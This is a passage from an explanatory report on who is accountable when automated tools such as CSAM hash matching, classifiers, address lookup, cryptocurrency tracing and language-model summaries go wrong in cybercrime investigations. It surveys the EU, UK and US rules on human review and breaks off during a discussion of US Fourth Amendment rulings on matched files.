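# Accountability for automated decisions in cybercrime investigation and the role of human review

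## How automated tools shape a cybercrime investigation, and who can be held to account

Cybercrime investigation is the police work of finding out who committed an offence through computers or networks and gathering evidence that a court will accept. The offences include bank fraud, hacking and the trade in child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Much of this work now starts with software. Providers (the companies that run email, storage and social media services) scan their customers' files for illegal images and report what they find. Other programs rank fraud complaints, link accounts to people, follow cryptocurrency payments and search seized phones. *Improving Cybercrime Detection and Digital Forensics Investigations with Artificial Intelligence* (Sanna, Regano and colleagues, 2025) describes uses for AI in every phase of digital forensics (the examination of devices after a crime), from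 spotting phones at the scene to drafting the expert's report.

An automated decision in a cybercrime investigation is a step that software takes or largely determines. Some are easy to recognise, such as naming a suspect from a photograph. Others are less obvious, as when triage software sorts ten thousand reports by urgency and so determines which ones nobody will read, because the police run out of time before they reach the bottom of the list. When such a step goes wrong, an innocent person may end up in jail. Working out who is accountable requires knowing what the software did and what each person involved was able to see.

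### The tools and their usual errors

The simplest tool is the exact hash match. A hash function turns a file into a short string of numbers and letters, and the same file always produces the same string. A provider keeps a list of hashes of known illegal files and compares every upload with it. *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explains that a trained Google employee or contractor views and classifies each file before its hash, and only its hash, goes into the company's database. Two different files almost never share an exact hash, so a wrong match usually means that someone misclassified a picture when adding it to the list, and every later copy of it is wrongly flagged too. The method also misses many illegal files, because saving a picture at a slightly lower quality changes its hash completely.

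Hashes that tolerate small changes can also match altered copies of an image. The program reduces each image to a coarse pattern and reports a match if two patterns differ by less than a chosen limit. A looser limit catches more altered copies but also more innocent lookalikes. Google's tool for video, CSAI Match, flags a file when any part of it matches part of a known video, so a match may mean an identical copy, a modified one, or a clip mixed in with lawful footage. An officer who reads "match" on a report may not be able to tell which of these it means.

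A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples and then scores files that nobody has seen before. Its operator sets the score above which it flags a file. The typical error is the false positive, a lawful file flagged as illegal, and when illegal files are rare, most flags can be wrong. In an invented example, one upload in 100,000 is illegal, and the classifier catches 95% of illegal files but also flags 0.1% of lawful ones. Among ten million uploads, it would flag 95 of the 100 illegal files and about 10,000 lawful ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

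People decide where to set the limit by judging which mistake is worse. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. A provider that fears missing an abused child will also accept more false alarms.

Address lookup starts from the internet address that an online service recorded when someone uploaded a file. Police ask the internet company which customer held that address at that moment. The company names the customer who pays the bill, but someone else may have uploaded the file. Companies also reassign addresses, sometimes within hours, and some share one address among many customers, so an error in the time or a missing technical detail can lead police to the wrong person.

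Cryptocurrency tracing faces a similar problem of attribution, or linking an account, address or payment to a particular person. Bitcoin and similar currencies keep a public ledger of every payment, but the ledger shows addresses, which are strings of characters, instead of names. Tracing software groups addresses that seem to have one owner, often by assuming that one person controls all the addresses that fund a single payment. It then follows the money to an exchange, a business that trades cryptocurrency and usually holds its customers' identity documents. When strangers pool their payments to hide the trail, the assumption fails and the software wrongly treats them as one owner.

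Police use language models late in a case to summarize the contents of seized phones, when they hold more messages than anyone can read. The characteristic error is hallucination, a fluent statement that the data doesn't support. A summary can also leave out a message that clears the suspect, which is harder to notice. Sanna and colleagues pair each phase of forensic work with a human check. The examiner should look for misclassified files in the analysis phase and check for consistency in the reporting phase.

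People make all these mistakes too, but one person's mistakes affect only the cases that person handles. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, call this the difference between "retail" and "wholesale" bias. They imagine a caseworker who unconsciously favours people with asymmetrical eyebrows. At 12 cases a day, the bias affects about 3,000 people a year. If 300 caseworkers in 30 offices use software with the same bias, it affects up to 900,000, and none of them can avoid it by asking for a different caseworker.

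### One case in six decisions

The Johnson case shows how little human attention the early steps may involve. In October 2020 Google's software flagged files in Stephen Johnson's storage account and sent nineteen reports, with no employee looking at them, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC is the US clearing house for such reports, called CyberTips. Its computers ran a preliminary check, again without human input, and passed the reports on to a Washington detective, who opened a few of the videos and confirmed what they were. Warrants followed, and police arrested Johnson a year after the first flag. The software had flagged the files correctly, and a jury convicted him.

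In an invented case that follows the same route but goes wrong, a grandfather stores a family photograph of a toddler at bath time in an online account that carries only a nickname. The provider's classifier scores the photograph 0.91 and flags it because the provider has set the limit at 0.90. No person sees the picture or the score. The vendor that trained the model could be held to account for how well it tells family pictures from abuse, and the provider for the limit it chose.

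The provider's system then sends a report without anybody opening the file. US law does not require providers to search for CSAM, but they must report it once they have actual knowledge of it. The provider largely decides whether an employee looks first. According to the D.C. Circuit, Google sometimes, but not always, has a person confirm a match. The provider's managers are the ones who could explain why nobody opened the file.

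Software at the clearing house estimates the location of the internet address and forwards the report to a police unit there. The report is one of a very large number, and no staff member sees it. The law requires the clearing house to make reports available to the police, so it can hardly be faulted for passing this one on. It could still have to explain how clearly it tells the police on its form that no one has viewed the file.

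A police analyst is the first person to see the picture, though in parts of the United States the analyst would need a warrant to look at it. The report is already labelled "apparent CSAM", and the analyst, who has forty more reports waiting, takes a quick look and agrees. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers have studied in many experiments. The analyst then looks up the internet address but enters the wrong time. The provider logged the upload at 23:40 in Coordinated Universal Time, and the analyst enters 23:40 local time. The internet company's system therefore returns only the name of the customer who had the address five hours later, a man two streets away from the grandfather, with no indication that the match could be wrong. The analyst could be held to account for both errors, and so could the supervisor who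 approved the result without comparing the times.

A detective puts all this into an affidavit, a prosecutor approves it, and a judge reads it. The judge sees a few pages of text with a report from a well-known company, an analyst's description of an image, a name and a street. The affidavit leaves out the score of 0.91 and the time zone. The judge has to decide whether the facts as sworn justify a search and an arrest, and they seem to. The detective answers for the truth of the affidavit, and the prosecutor for what they failed to ask. Appeal is the main way to correct a judge's decision. Good questions can matter at this stage. In the Johnson case, a prosecutor asked the detective how Google reviewed and fingerprinted files, and the detective set the first warrant application aside as a result.

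The officer who makes the arrest has the least information of anyone involved. The officer has a signed warrant and a suspect who says he doesn't know what it is about, which a guilty person might also say. The name on the warrant is the result of five earlier decisions, and a person looked at the picture in only one of them. The officer and the supervisor could still have to explain why they arrested him before anyone had searched his devices for the account.

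### When a person checks

Human review is a person's check of a software output, and its effect depends on when it happens. Review before action can catch a mistake before it causes harm, as when a provider's employee opens the file before a report goes out. A human is in the loop if the step cannot go ahead without that person's approval. Review after action happens once the police have acted, so a prosecutor who rereads the file a week after the arrest can drop the charge but cannot undo the search of the house or what the neighbours saw.

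Spot checks of a sample of outputs take little work and help estimate how often a tool errs, but they leave most outputs unexamined, and people can easily take false reassurance from a small sample. If one report in a hundred is wrong, a random sample of fifty will contain no wrong reports about three times in five. Review on complaint starts only when someone objects. A man under arrest can object because he knows that something has happened to him, but a fraud victim whose report a triage program placed at the bottom of the list cannot, because that person never learns of the ranking.

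Matthias thought that having an expert check everything in advance would be self-defeating for the cancer program, because the machine was built for places that have no pathologist, and nobody would need it if every machine came with an expert. Police and providers face a milder version of this problem. They bought the software because they could not read everything, so requiring a person to review every output either brings back the backlog or produces very short reviews.

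### Accountability, liability and blame

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, a narrower meaning than the everyday one and one that can be tested against facts. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may then face consequences, from bad publicity to a fine. A provider that publishes yearly totals of its reports is being transparent, but it is giving account in this sense only if a particular body can question it about them. A rule against arresting anyone on a software match alone is a form of control, because it steers conduct in advance, whereas accountability concerns what somebody has already done.

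Courts are only one kind of forum. Elected representatives can question a police chief, an inspectorate can review the force's records, a disciplinary tribunal can examine an officer's conduct against professional standards, and civil groups can demand a public explanation. Bovens doubts that answering to civil groups always amounts to full accountability, since they often cannot impose consequences.

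Identifying the actor is harder. When many people contribute to an outcome, outsiders struggle to tell who did what, which scholars call the problem of many hands. Bovens describes four ways a forum can respond: it can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual according to their own contribution. The last is the fairest but takes the most work. Holding the person at the top to account works well within a single organisation, but the invented case involves several. The police chief outranks the analyst but has no authority over the provider's engineers.

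A real case shows how an explanation can get lost between organisations. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, recounts the arrest of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent five months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota after face recognition software picked her out. The software's maker said police must corroborate a match independently. The police admitted errors, including relying on AI tools used by a "partner agency".

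Accountability, the duty to answer for what happened, differs from both legal liability and blame. Legal liability is a duty under law to pay compensation or accept punishment. It can exist where nobody explains anything, as when an insurer settles a claim, and can be absent where someone has a great deal to explain. Blame is the judgement that a person did wrong, and it needs no procedure. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) illustrates the distinction with a lorry driver who runs over a child through pure bad luck. The driver is not at fault and deserves no blame, but he still owes the family an account of what happened, and it would be callous to dismiss the accident as chance.

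### The responsibility gap

Two well-known ideas describe how, when machines are involved, nobody or the wrong person can end up being held responsible.

Matthias argues that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly answer for the harm a machine causes. People can justly be held responsible only for what they control. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. This arrangement fails with learning machines because the manufacturer can no longer predict the machine's behaviour and the operator cannot control it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read, so people can only probe it with test cases. Some systems also keep learning while in use, which makes those tests out of date.

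The main objection is that a person can be responsible for a harm without having control at the moment it happens. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI, compares the user of such a system to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not steer, but knew the risk and chose to drive. Anyone who knowingly uses a fallible system is in the same position, and a responsibility gap remains only where the harm was unforeseeable or another condition of responsibility is not met. This seems right for most police uses. A provider that lets a classifier report family photographs without anyone looking at them first can foresee that some reports will be wrong, even if it cannot foresee which ones. The address lookup in the invented case did not involve machine learning.

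Kiener goes further and argues that there is too much responsibility, rather than none as Matthias claims. In Kiener's view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. After an accident with a self-driving vehicle, the people who might have to answer include software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users. The practical difficulty is then dealing with so many responsible people, which fits the six decisions above fairly well.

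### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can wrongly take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water in a crucial tank, and the indirect reading the operators relied on was false. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic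 braking had been switched off.

Elish also explains why operators perform badly in this role. As automation increases, pilots' awareness generally falls and their skills fade, yet they must take control at the worst moment. An analyst with forty reports waiting has a similar, though duller, job. Elish notes limits to the idea. After the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and plaintiffs blamed the software and its manufacturer, partly because months of inquiry had come before the publicity. The argument also concerns public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability.

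The chief objection is that a handful of famous accidents cannot show where blame usually goes, and experimental results are mixed. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) supports Elish. In four studies, about 1,800 people read about a mistake in processing bank loans and judged how responsible one human team member was. They assigned that person 7 to 14 points more on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, apparently because they saw the AI as less free to act otherwise. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 36% of 199 American mock jurors put some of the fault on the AI system itself. Once the jurors learned that an AI cannot legally bear fault, much of that share moved to the person using the system or to the victim, who may never have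 operated it. These findings may not apply to police officers, who, unlike loan officers and chatbot users, have legal powers and a duty to check before using them.

That duty affects whether blame is misplaced. In the invented case, the arresting officer comes close to Elish's description, having been given a name on a warrant without knowing how it got there. The analyst fits the description less well. The photograph's label came from a model the analyst could not examine, but the analyst was responsible for getting the hour wrong, and a colleague with the provider's log could have caught that mistake in a minute.

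## What the law requires of human review

Whether it is fair to blame an analyst for approving a wrong match depends partly on what the law required the analyst to do. No single statute sets out how police must check their software's output. In the European Union (EU), the rules come from a data protection directive for police, the AI Act, a temporary law on scanning private messages, and rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. The United Kingdom rewrote its rules in 2025, and the United States has a White House memorandum for federal agencies. The rules differ in what a reviewer must be able to see and do, what records are required, and who can act if the review fails.

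### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive covers police, prosecutors and other criminal justice bodies. Article 11 bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A member state can authorise such decisions by law, but the law must contain safeguards, including at least a right to obtain human intervention from the police force or other body responsible. According to the directive's preamble, the person should also be able to give their side, get an explanation and challenge the result. Each country had to write the directive into national law, and officers follow the national text.

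Whether Article 11 applies depends mostly on the word "solely". In the invented case of the grandfather's photograph, an analyst looked at the picture, a detective swore an affidavit and a judge signed a warrant. A court would probably find that people made all of those decisions, even though none of them knew how the name had come about. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies and most public bodies, contains a similar rule. Europe's data protection authorities say in joint guidelines on that rule that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The arrested man would therefore have to show that the analyst's quick look was only a token gesture. Article 11 does not require the analyst to record what they checked. Another article requires forces to log who consulted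 data, when and why, so the log might show that the analyst opened the report at 10:14, but not whether they compared the time zones.

Fraud triage fits the ban better. Suppose a program ranks a victim's report so low that the force closes it unread. No person took part in the decision, so the only question is whether losing an investigation "significantly affects" the victim. It plainly might for someone who has lost their savings, although the police could reply that they never promised to investigate every report. The victim doesn't know about the ranking and is unlikely to bring the case that would settle the question.

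National data protection authorities enforce the directive. They can investigate a police force and order it to change its practice, but they have no power over courts acting in their judicial role, so they cannot review how the judge reads the affidavit.

### When a score counts as a decision

If one organisation produces a score and another acts on it, each can say that the other made the decision. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21) in December 2023, holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a German applicant a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court reasoned that this view would leave a gap in the applicant's protection, because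 the lender usually could not explain the score and the agency would have no duty to. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every application for a consumer loan.

The judgment interprets the GDPR and left open whether the same test applies to the police under Article 11, though the wording is similar. If it does, a court would have to ask how strongly analysts draw on a label such as "apparent CSAM". A unit that accepts 99 labels out of 100 may be relying heavily on them, or it may be reviewing carefully and using a very accurate tool. To tell which, the court would need to know what the analysts did with the reports that the software got wrong.

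The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU bodies such as the police agency Europol handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) reaches a similar view from a practical angle. The paper offers no legal interpretation and so adds no duties, but it is useful for judging whether existing duties are met. It defines oversight as "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the decisions, and as "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume the system is deciding by itself and arrange oversight accordingly.

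The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives a police example, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in England introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. The EDPS also doubts that people with formal authority to overrule a system will use that authority. They may fear the consequences if the system later proves right, or feel unqualified to challenge a calculation they don't understand.

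To help them, it recommends that systems display a confidence score and a clear rationale, and stop or alert a person when a case falls outside what the system can handle. Someone has to design a system to do this. The analyst in the invented case saw only the label, and might have looked at the photograph for longer after learning that it had barely crossed the classifier's threshold.

### What the Court of Justice expects of a reviewer

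The Court has given its most detailed account of human review in a case about air travel. Under the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive, airlines send booking data to a special unit in each country, which compares it with databases and with criteria for suspicious travel. A member of the unit must individually review every match before the unit passes it on. The Belgian association Ligue des droits humains challenged the scheme, and in June 2022 the Court upheld it (case C-817/19), but only by reading strict conditions into it. One reason for the conditions was that human review in 2018 and 2019 had found at least five out of six matches to be wrong.

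National law must give the unit's staff clear and precise rules for examining a match, with objective criteria for judging whether the traveller may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff must document the review so that others can check later whether it was lawful. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result. If a traveller goes to court, both the traveller and the judge must normally be able to examine the criteria and how the program worked.

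The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human involvement. One reason was that it might be impossible to find out why such a system had produced a match, which would leave the traveller unable to contest it. Matthias concluded from much the same opacity that nobody could fairly be held responsible, whereas the Court concluded that the authorities may not use such a system for this purpose. The ruling does not clearly cover a model that learns once and then stays fixed, as many classifiers do.

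These conditions bind the passenger data units. A lawyer for someone wrongly identified through a CSAM report could argue that the same rights to privacy and data protection require the same review. The police could answer that passenger screening covers millions of people whom nobody suspects, while a report concerns one file. However, the scanning that found the file also covered everybody. Under the passenger data standard, the analyst in the invented case would have had to follow a written procedure for checking a match and keep a record of doing so. Such a procedure would likely include an instruction to convert the time zone.

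A second ruling, *La Quadrature du Net* (case C-470/21, April 2024), concerns address lookup more directly. The Court considered a French authority that pursued people for sharing copyrighted works online. Rights holders collected the internet addresses of suspected file sharers, and the authority obtained the matching names from internet companies in a largely automated process. The authority sent warnings for the first two occasions and could refer a third to prosecutors.

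The Court accepted that the authority could obtain names without prior approval, provided the internet companies stored the addresses strictly apart from other data, so that nobody could build a picture of a customer's private life. By the third time the authority sought to link a person's name to the works, the list of works might itself reveal intimate matters, so a court or independent body had to review the case first. This review could not be entirely automated because, the Court reasoned, weighing a person's privacy against the needs of an investigation requires a human being.

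This offers little to the man two streets away from the grandfather, because the police could probably have obtained the man's name without prior review. The Court also required an independent body to examine the French authority's system regularly, including how reliably it detects offences. A similar audit of police lookups might have helped him, because it could show that analysts were entering local time where the log used Coordinated Universal Time.

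### The AI Act's duties

Data protection law regulates automated decisions, and the AI Act (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) also regulates the tools used to make them. Its main duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as a tendency that overseers must be able to remain aware of.

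Article 26 sets duties for the organisation that uses the system, such as a police force. The organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary. Six months is short for this kind of work, since police arrested Johnson a year after Google's software first flagged his files. The logs mainly record what the system did. They must identify the people who verified a result only if the system is used for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a face. Two people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this rule for the police where it would be disproportionate. With any other high-risk tool, the reviewer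 can agree with the output without recording reasons.

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the assessment must describe the human oversight measures and what the organisation will do if a risk materialises. A police force writes this assessment itself and notifies a market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. For police tools, member states must give that role to a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence. Each state decides how far that body may fine public authorities.

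### Testing three tools against the high-risk list

Point 6 of Annex III to the Act lists five high-risk uses in law enforcement: assessing a person's risk of becoming a crime victim, lie detection, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing a person's risk of offending, and profiling people during an investigation. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their behaviour or interests. In May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation of this list in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (European Commission, 2026). According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, and the draft's examples could still change.

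A CSAM classifier falls outside the high-risk list in most settings. When an online service runs one, point 6 does not apply, because a company that scans voluntarily or to meet a legal duty is acting on its own behalf and not for the police. When the police run one, the Commission still places it outside the evidence category because it only flags content. The draft treats software that sorts images into new, known and deepfake material for prioritisation the same way. However, a tool that checks whether a picture collected as evidence is a deepfake is high-risk under the draft. The same model could therefore be high-risk or not, depending on the purpose its developer declares. A classifier that scored account holders instead of files would probably count as profiling.

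Wallet tracing is closer to being high-risk. The Commission does not classify software that detects suspicious patterns of transactions as high-risk, even if police can use the result to link a payment to a person. If the system also draws on names, account numbers or other personal data and assesses the person's characteristics, it becomes high-risk. A program that only groups addresses and follows payments to an exchange is therefore probably not high-risk. Adding a module that rates the exchange's customer as a likely money launderer would make the whole product high-risk, since the Commission assesses connected modules together. A grouping rule that a programmer wrote by hand may not count as AI under the Act, even if it wrongly treats many people as one owner.

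Whether a language model that summarises a seized phone is high-risk depends on what the tool does and who reads the summary. The Commission lists many tasks that do not count as evaluating the reliability of evidence, including search, translation, transcription, data extraction and the reconstruction of timelines. Summarising is not on the list, but a summary that only shortens the messages resembles these tasks, and a police force would probably treat it as exempt. If the tool also points out inconsistencies in a witness's statements, it is evaluating evidence and becomes high-risk. The Commission suggests that software which summarises or selects the key arguments for a judge could fall under a separate high-risk category for the courts.

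The distinction is hard to defend for summaries, because a tool can leave out the one message that clears a suspect without assessing anybody's reliability. In a paper on police image tools, the legal scholar Solarczyk Krausová names "silent omission" alongside automation bias as something police organisations need safeguards against. The Commission recognises the underlying problem elsewhere in the draft. Developers can claim an exemption for a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural task, but the Commission would normally refuse it to software that ranks material or labels it "useful" or "less useful", because such labels influence the human assessment that follows. This test does not apply to triage tools that are not on the list.

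If the final guidelines keep these examples, Articles 14, 26 and 27 will not require human review when police use any of the three tools in the ordinary way. A developer cannot take a listed system out of the high-risk category simply by requiring an officer to check its output, because the Commission considers that human involvement does not change the system's purpose. By the same logic, heavy reliance by officers does not make an unlisted tool high-risk.

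### What applies in December 2026

Even for listed systems, the duties do not yet apply. The AI Act originally applied them from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). It said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities.

| Duty | Date from which it applies |
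|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11, through national law | May 2018 |
| AI Act ban on predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act duty to support staff's AI literacy, in its present wording | 27 July 2026 |
| AI Act Articles 14, 26 and 27 for systems on the Annex III list | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for public authorities' older systems whose design has not changed significantly | 2 August 2030 |

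The 2030 date may cover more tools than it first appears to because, according to the preamble to the omnibus, the grace period applies to a type and model of system, not to each copy. If a company sells the first copy of a risk-scoring tool in November 2027, a police force that buys the same unchanged tool in 2029 can also wait until August 2030.

Of the duties in the table on training the people who use these tools, only the literacy duty already applies. It also covers tools outside the high-risk list. Organisations used to have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy as far as they could. Since July they have only had to "take measures to support" its development, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. A force that sent the analyst an online course on classifiers has probably complied, even if the analyst didn't finish it.

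The omnibus also settled that bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain the documents the AI Act requires by applying to the market surveillance authority. The authority must request the documents from the developer or the police force if necessary. There will be few such documents to request until the high-risk duties begin.

### Scanning private messages

One EU law requires human review before some suspicions are reported to the police. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic messages, and in 2021 the EU adopted Regulation 2021/1232, a temporary exemption that let messaging and webmail services scan for child sexual abuse. One condition was that providers could not report suspected grooming of a child, or material not previously identified as child sexual abuse material, "without prior human confirmation". This applied to reports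 to the police and to organisations such as NCMEC, the US clearing house.

Known material was exempt from this human check, so a service could report a hash match without anyone opening the file. This is riskier with hashes that tolerate small changes than with exact hashes, because a provider that treats every near match as known material could report an innocent file that only looks similar.

The regulation also required providers to publish yearly figures on errors and give users a way to complain, and data protection authorities supervised compliance. It did not require the employee who confirmed a picture to record the reasons. It also did not cover online storage, because it was an exemption from a confidentiality rule that applies only to communications. The grandfather merely stored his photograph, so the requirement for an employee to look at it before any report went out would not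 have helped him. It would have applied if he had emailed the photograph through a European webmail account.

The exemption expired on 3 April 2026 after lawmakers failed to agree on an extension. Parliament had objected to a version without review by a judge. Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal* reports that by July Parliament had accepted that such review would be hard to impose and asked only that encrypted messages be excluded. Parliament adopted its amendments on 9 July (European Parliament, *Combating child sexual abuse*, 2026), and two weeks later the member states approved a new temporary regime. It excludes end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

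The new exemption for services that scan private messages in the EU runs until 8 April 2028, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks for child sexual abuse material*. Lawmakers reinstated the earlier scheme instead of designing another, so the rule on human confirmation has presumably returned too. Both the exemption and that rule had been out of force for more than three months before the reinstatement.

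The permanent law has been in negotiation since the Commission proposed it in May 2022. The original proposal would have let courts or independent authorities order a service to scan. The member states dropped compulsory scanning from their common position in November 2025, and they were still negotiating with Parliament when the temporary regime returned in July 2026.

### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

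The United Kingdom adopted the EU's rule when it wrote the Law Enforcement Directive into its Data Protection Act 2018. Police could not take a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless a law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, now allows police to take such decisions if they provide safeguards. The old restriction still applies in substance to decisions that use sensitive data, including information about health, ethnicity or sex life and biometric data that identifies someone.

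The 2025 Act improves on the EU text in one respect, by stating that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Parliament did not define the phrase further, but ministers can do so by regulation. An analyst who approves a label in a few seconds may not be meaningfully involved, although the Act sets no minimum time and does not list what the analyst must see.

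The normal safeguards entitle a person to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Police can withhold all of these where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. In a secret investigation, this reconsideration may be the only workable safeguard, because telling a suspect about an automated flag would give him time to destroy evidence. But it lets police act before the review, which may then come too late to prevent a wrongful search.

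The 2025 Act also removed the requirement for police systems to log the justification for consulting or disclosing personal data. They must still log when someone does so and, as far as possible, who it was. The Information Commissioner, who enforces these rules and can investigate and fine a force, therefore has fewer written reasons to examine.

### The US federal memorandum

The United States has no general statute on automated police decisions. The nearest federal equivalent is Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget sent to federal agencies in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees that decision. Because this test depends on how much an agency relies on the output, it could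 cover a CSAM classifier or a tracing tool that the Commission's draft would leave out.

The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI. They must test a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", and where appropriate give affected individuals timely human review and a chance to appeal. Each agency determines what is suitable. The memorandum does not specify what information the reviewer must have or require a record of each check, although the agency must document its impact assessment.

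The executive branch enforces the memorandum internally. An agency that cannot comply is supposed to stop using the system, but its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing and must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget. The memorandum gives individuals no right to sue and does not bind state and local police, who investigate many of the CyberTips that NCMEC forwards. For them, the most important federal rule on human review comes from the Constitution's limits on searches. Under those limits, whether police can legally open a file can depend on whether anyone at the provider looked at it first.

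## US court rulings on files that no person has viewed

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a judge's warrant to search something that a person can reasonably expect to keep private. The amendment restrains only the government, so private citizens who search someone's belongings on their own initiative don't violate it, and the police may use what they hand over. The private search doctrine also lets police repeat the citizens' search without a warrant, but not extend it. The doctrine matters for CyberTips because a private company has examined the file in some way before the police receive it.

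### The parcel and the films

The leading case is *United States v. Jacobsen*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Workers at Federal Express opened a damaged parcel and found a tube containing plastic bags of white powder. They put everything back and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agent reopened the parcel without a warrant, looked at the powder and tested a trace of it, which turned out to be cocaine. The Court found no violation of the Fourth Amendment. The workers had already seen the contents, so there was a "virtual certainty" that the agent would find nothing else of significance. The chemical test went further than the workers had, but it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in hiding that.

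Four years earlier, in *Walter v. United States*, a majority of the justices concluded that FBI agents had needed a warrant to watch a shipment of obscene films, though the justices could not agree on a single opinion. The shipment had reached the wrong recipient, who read the explicit descriptions on the boxes and held a film up to the light but could not make anything out. The agents then watched the films on a projector without a warrant. The recipient had not seen what was on the films, so the agents learned something new by watching them.

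In a hash match, software finds that a file has the same digital fingerprint as a picture that an employee of the provider viewed earlier, usually in a stranger's account. Nobody opens the new file. If the match counts as viewing the file, police may open it without a warrant, as they could with the parcel in *Jacobsen*, but if it is more like reading a label, they need a warrant, as they did for the films in *Walter*.

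The federal appeals courts, known as circuits, disagree about when police need a warrant to open a matched file. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let police open it without one. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits require a warrant unless a person has already viewed that particular file. An officer in Florida may therefore open a file without a warrant, while an officer in Virginia with an identical CyberTip must get one first.

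### Treating a match as a look

Judge Newsom's opinion for the Eleventh Circuit in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026) gives the fullest argument that police need no warrant. In May 2021, Yahoo and Google each flagged email accounts belonging to Richard Brillhart, a convicted sex offender in Florida. Yahoo's staff had viewed every file they reported. Google reported four files. Its staff had viewed three, and it sent the fourth because of a hash match. Katrina Lee, a police officer in Fort Myers, opened all the files without a warrant. She understood that nobody had viewed Brillhart's copy of the fourth file, but that someone at Google had once viewed a file with the same hash and judged it illegal.

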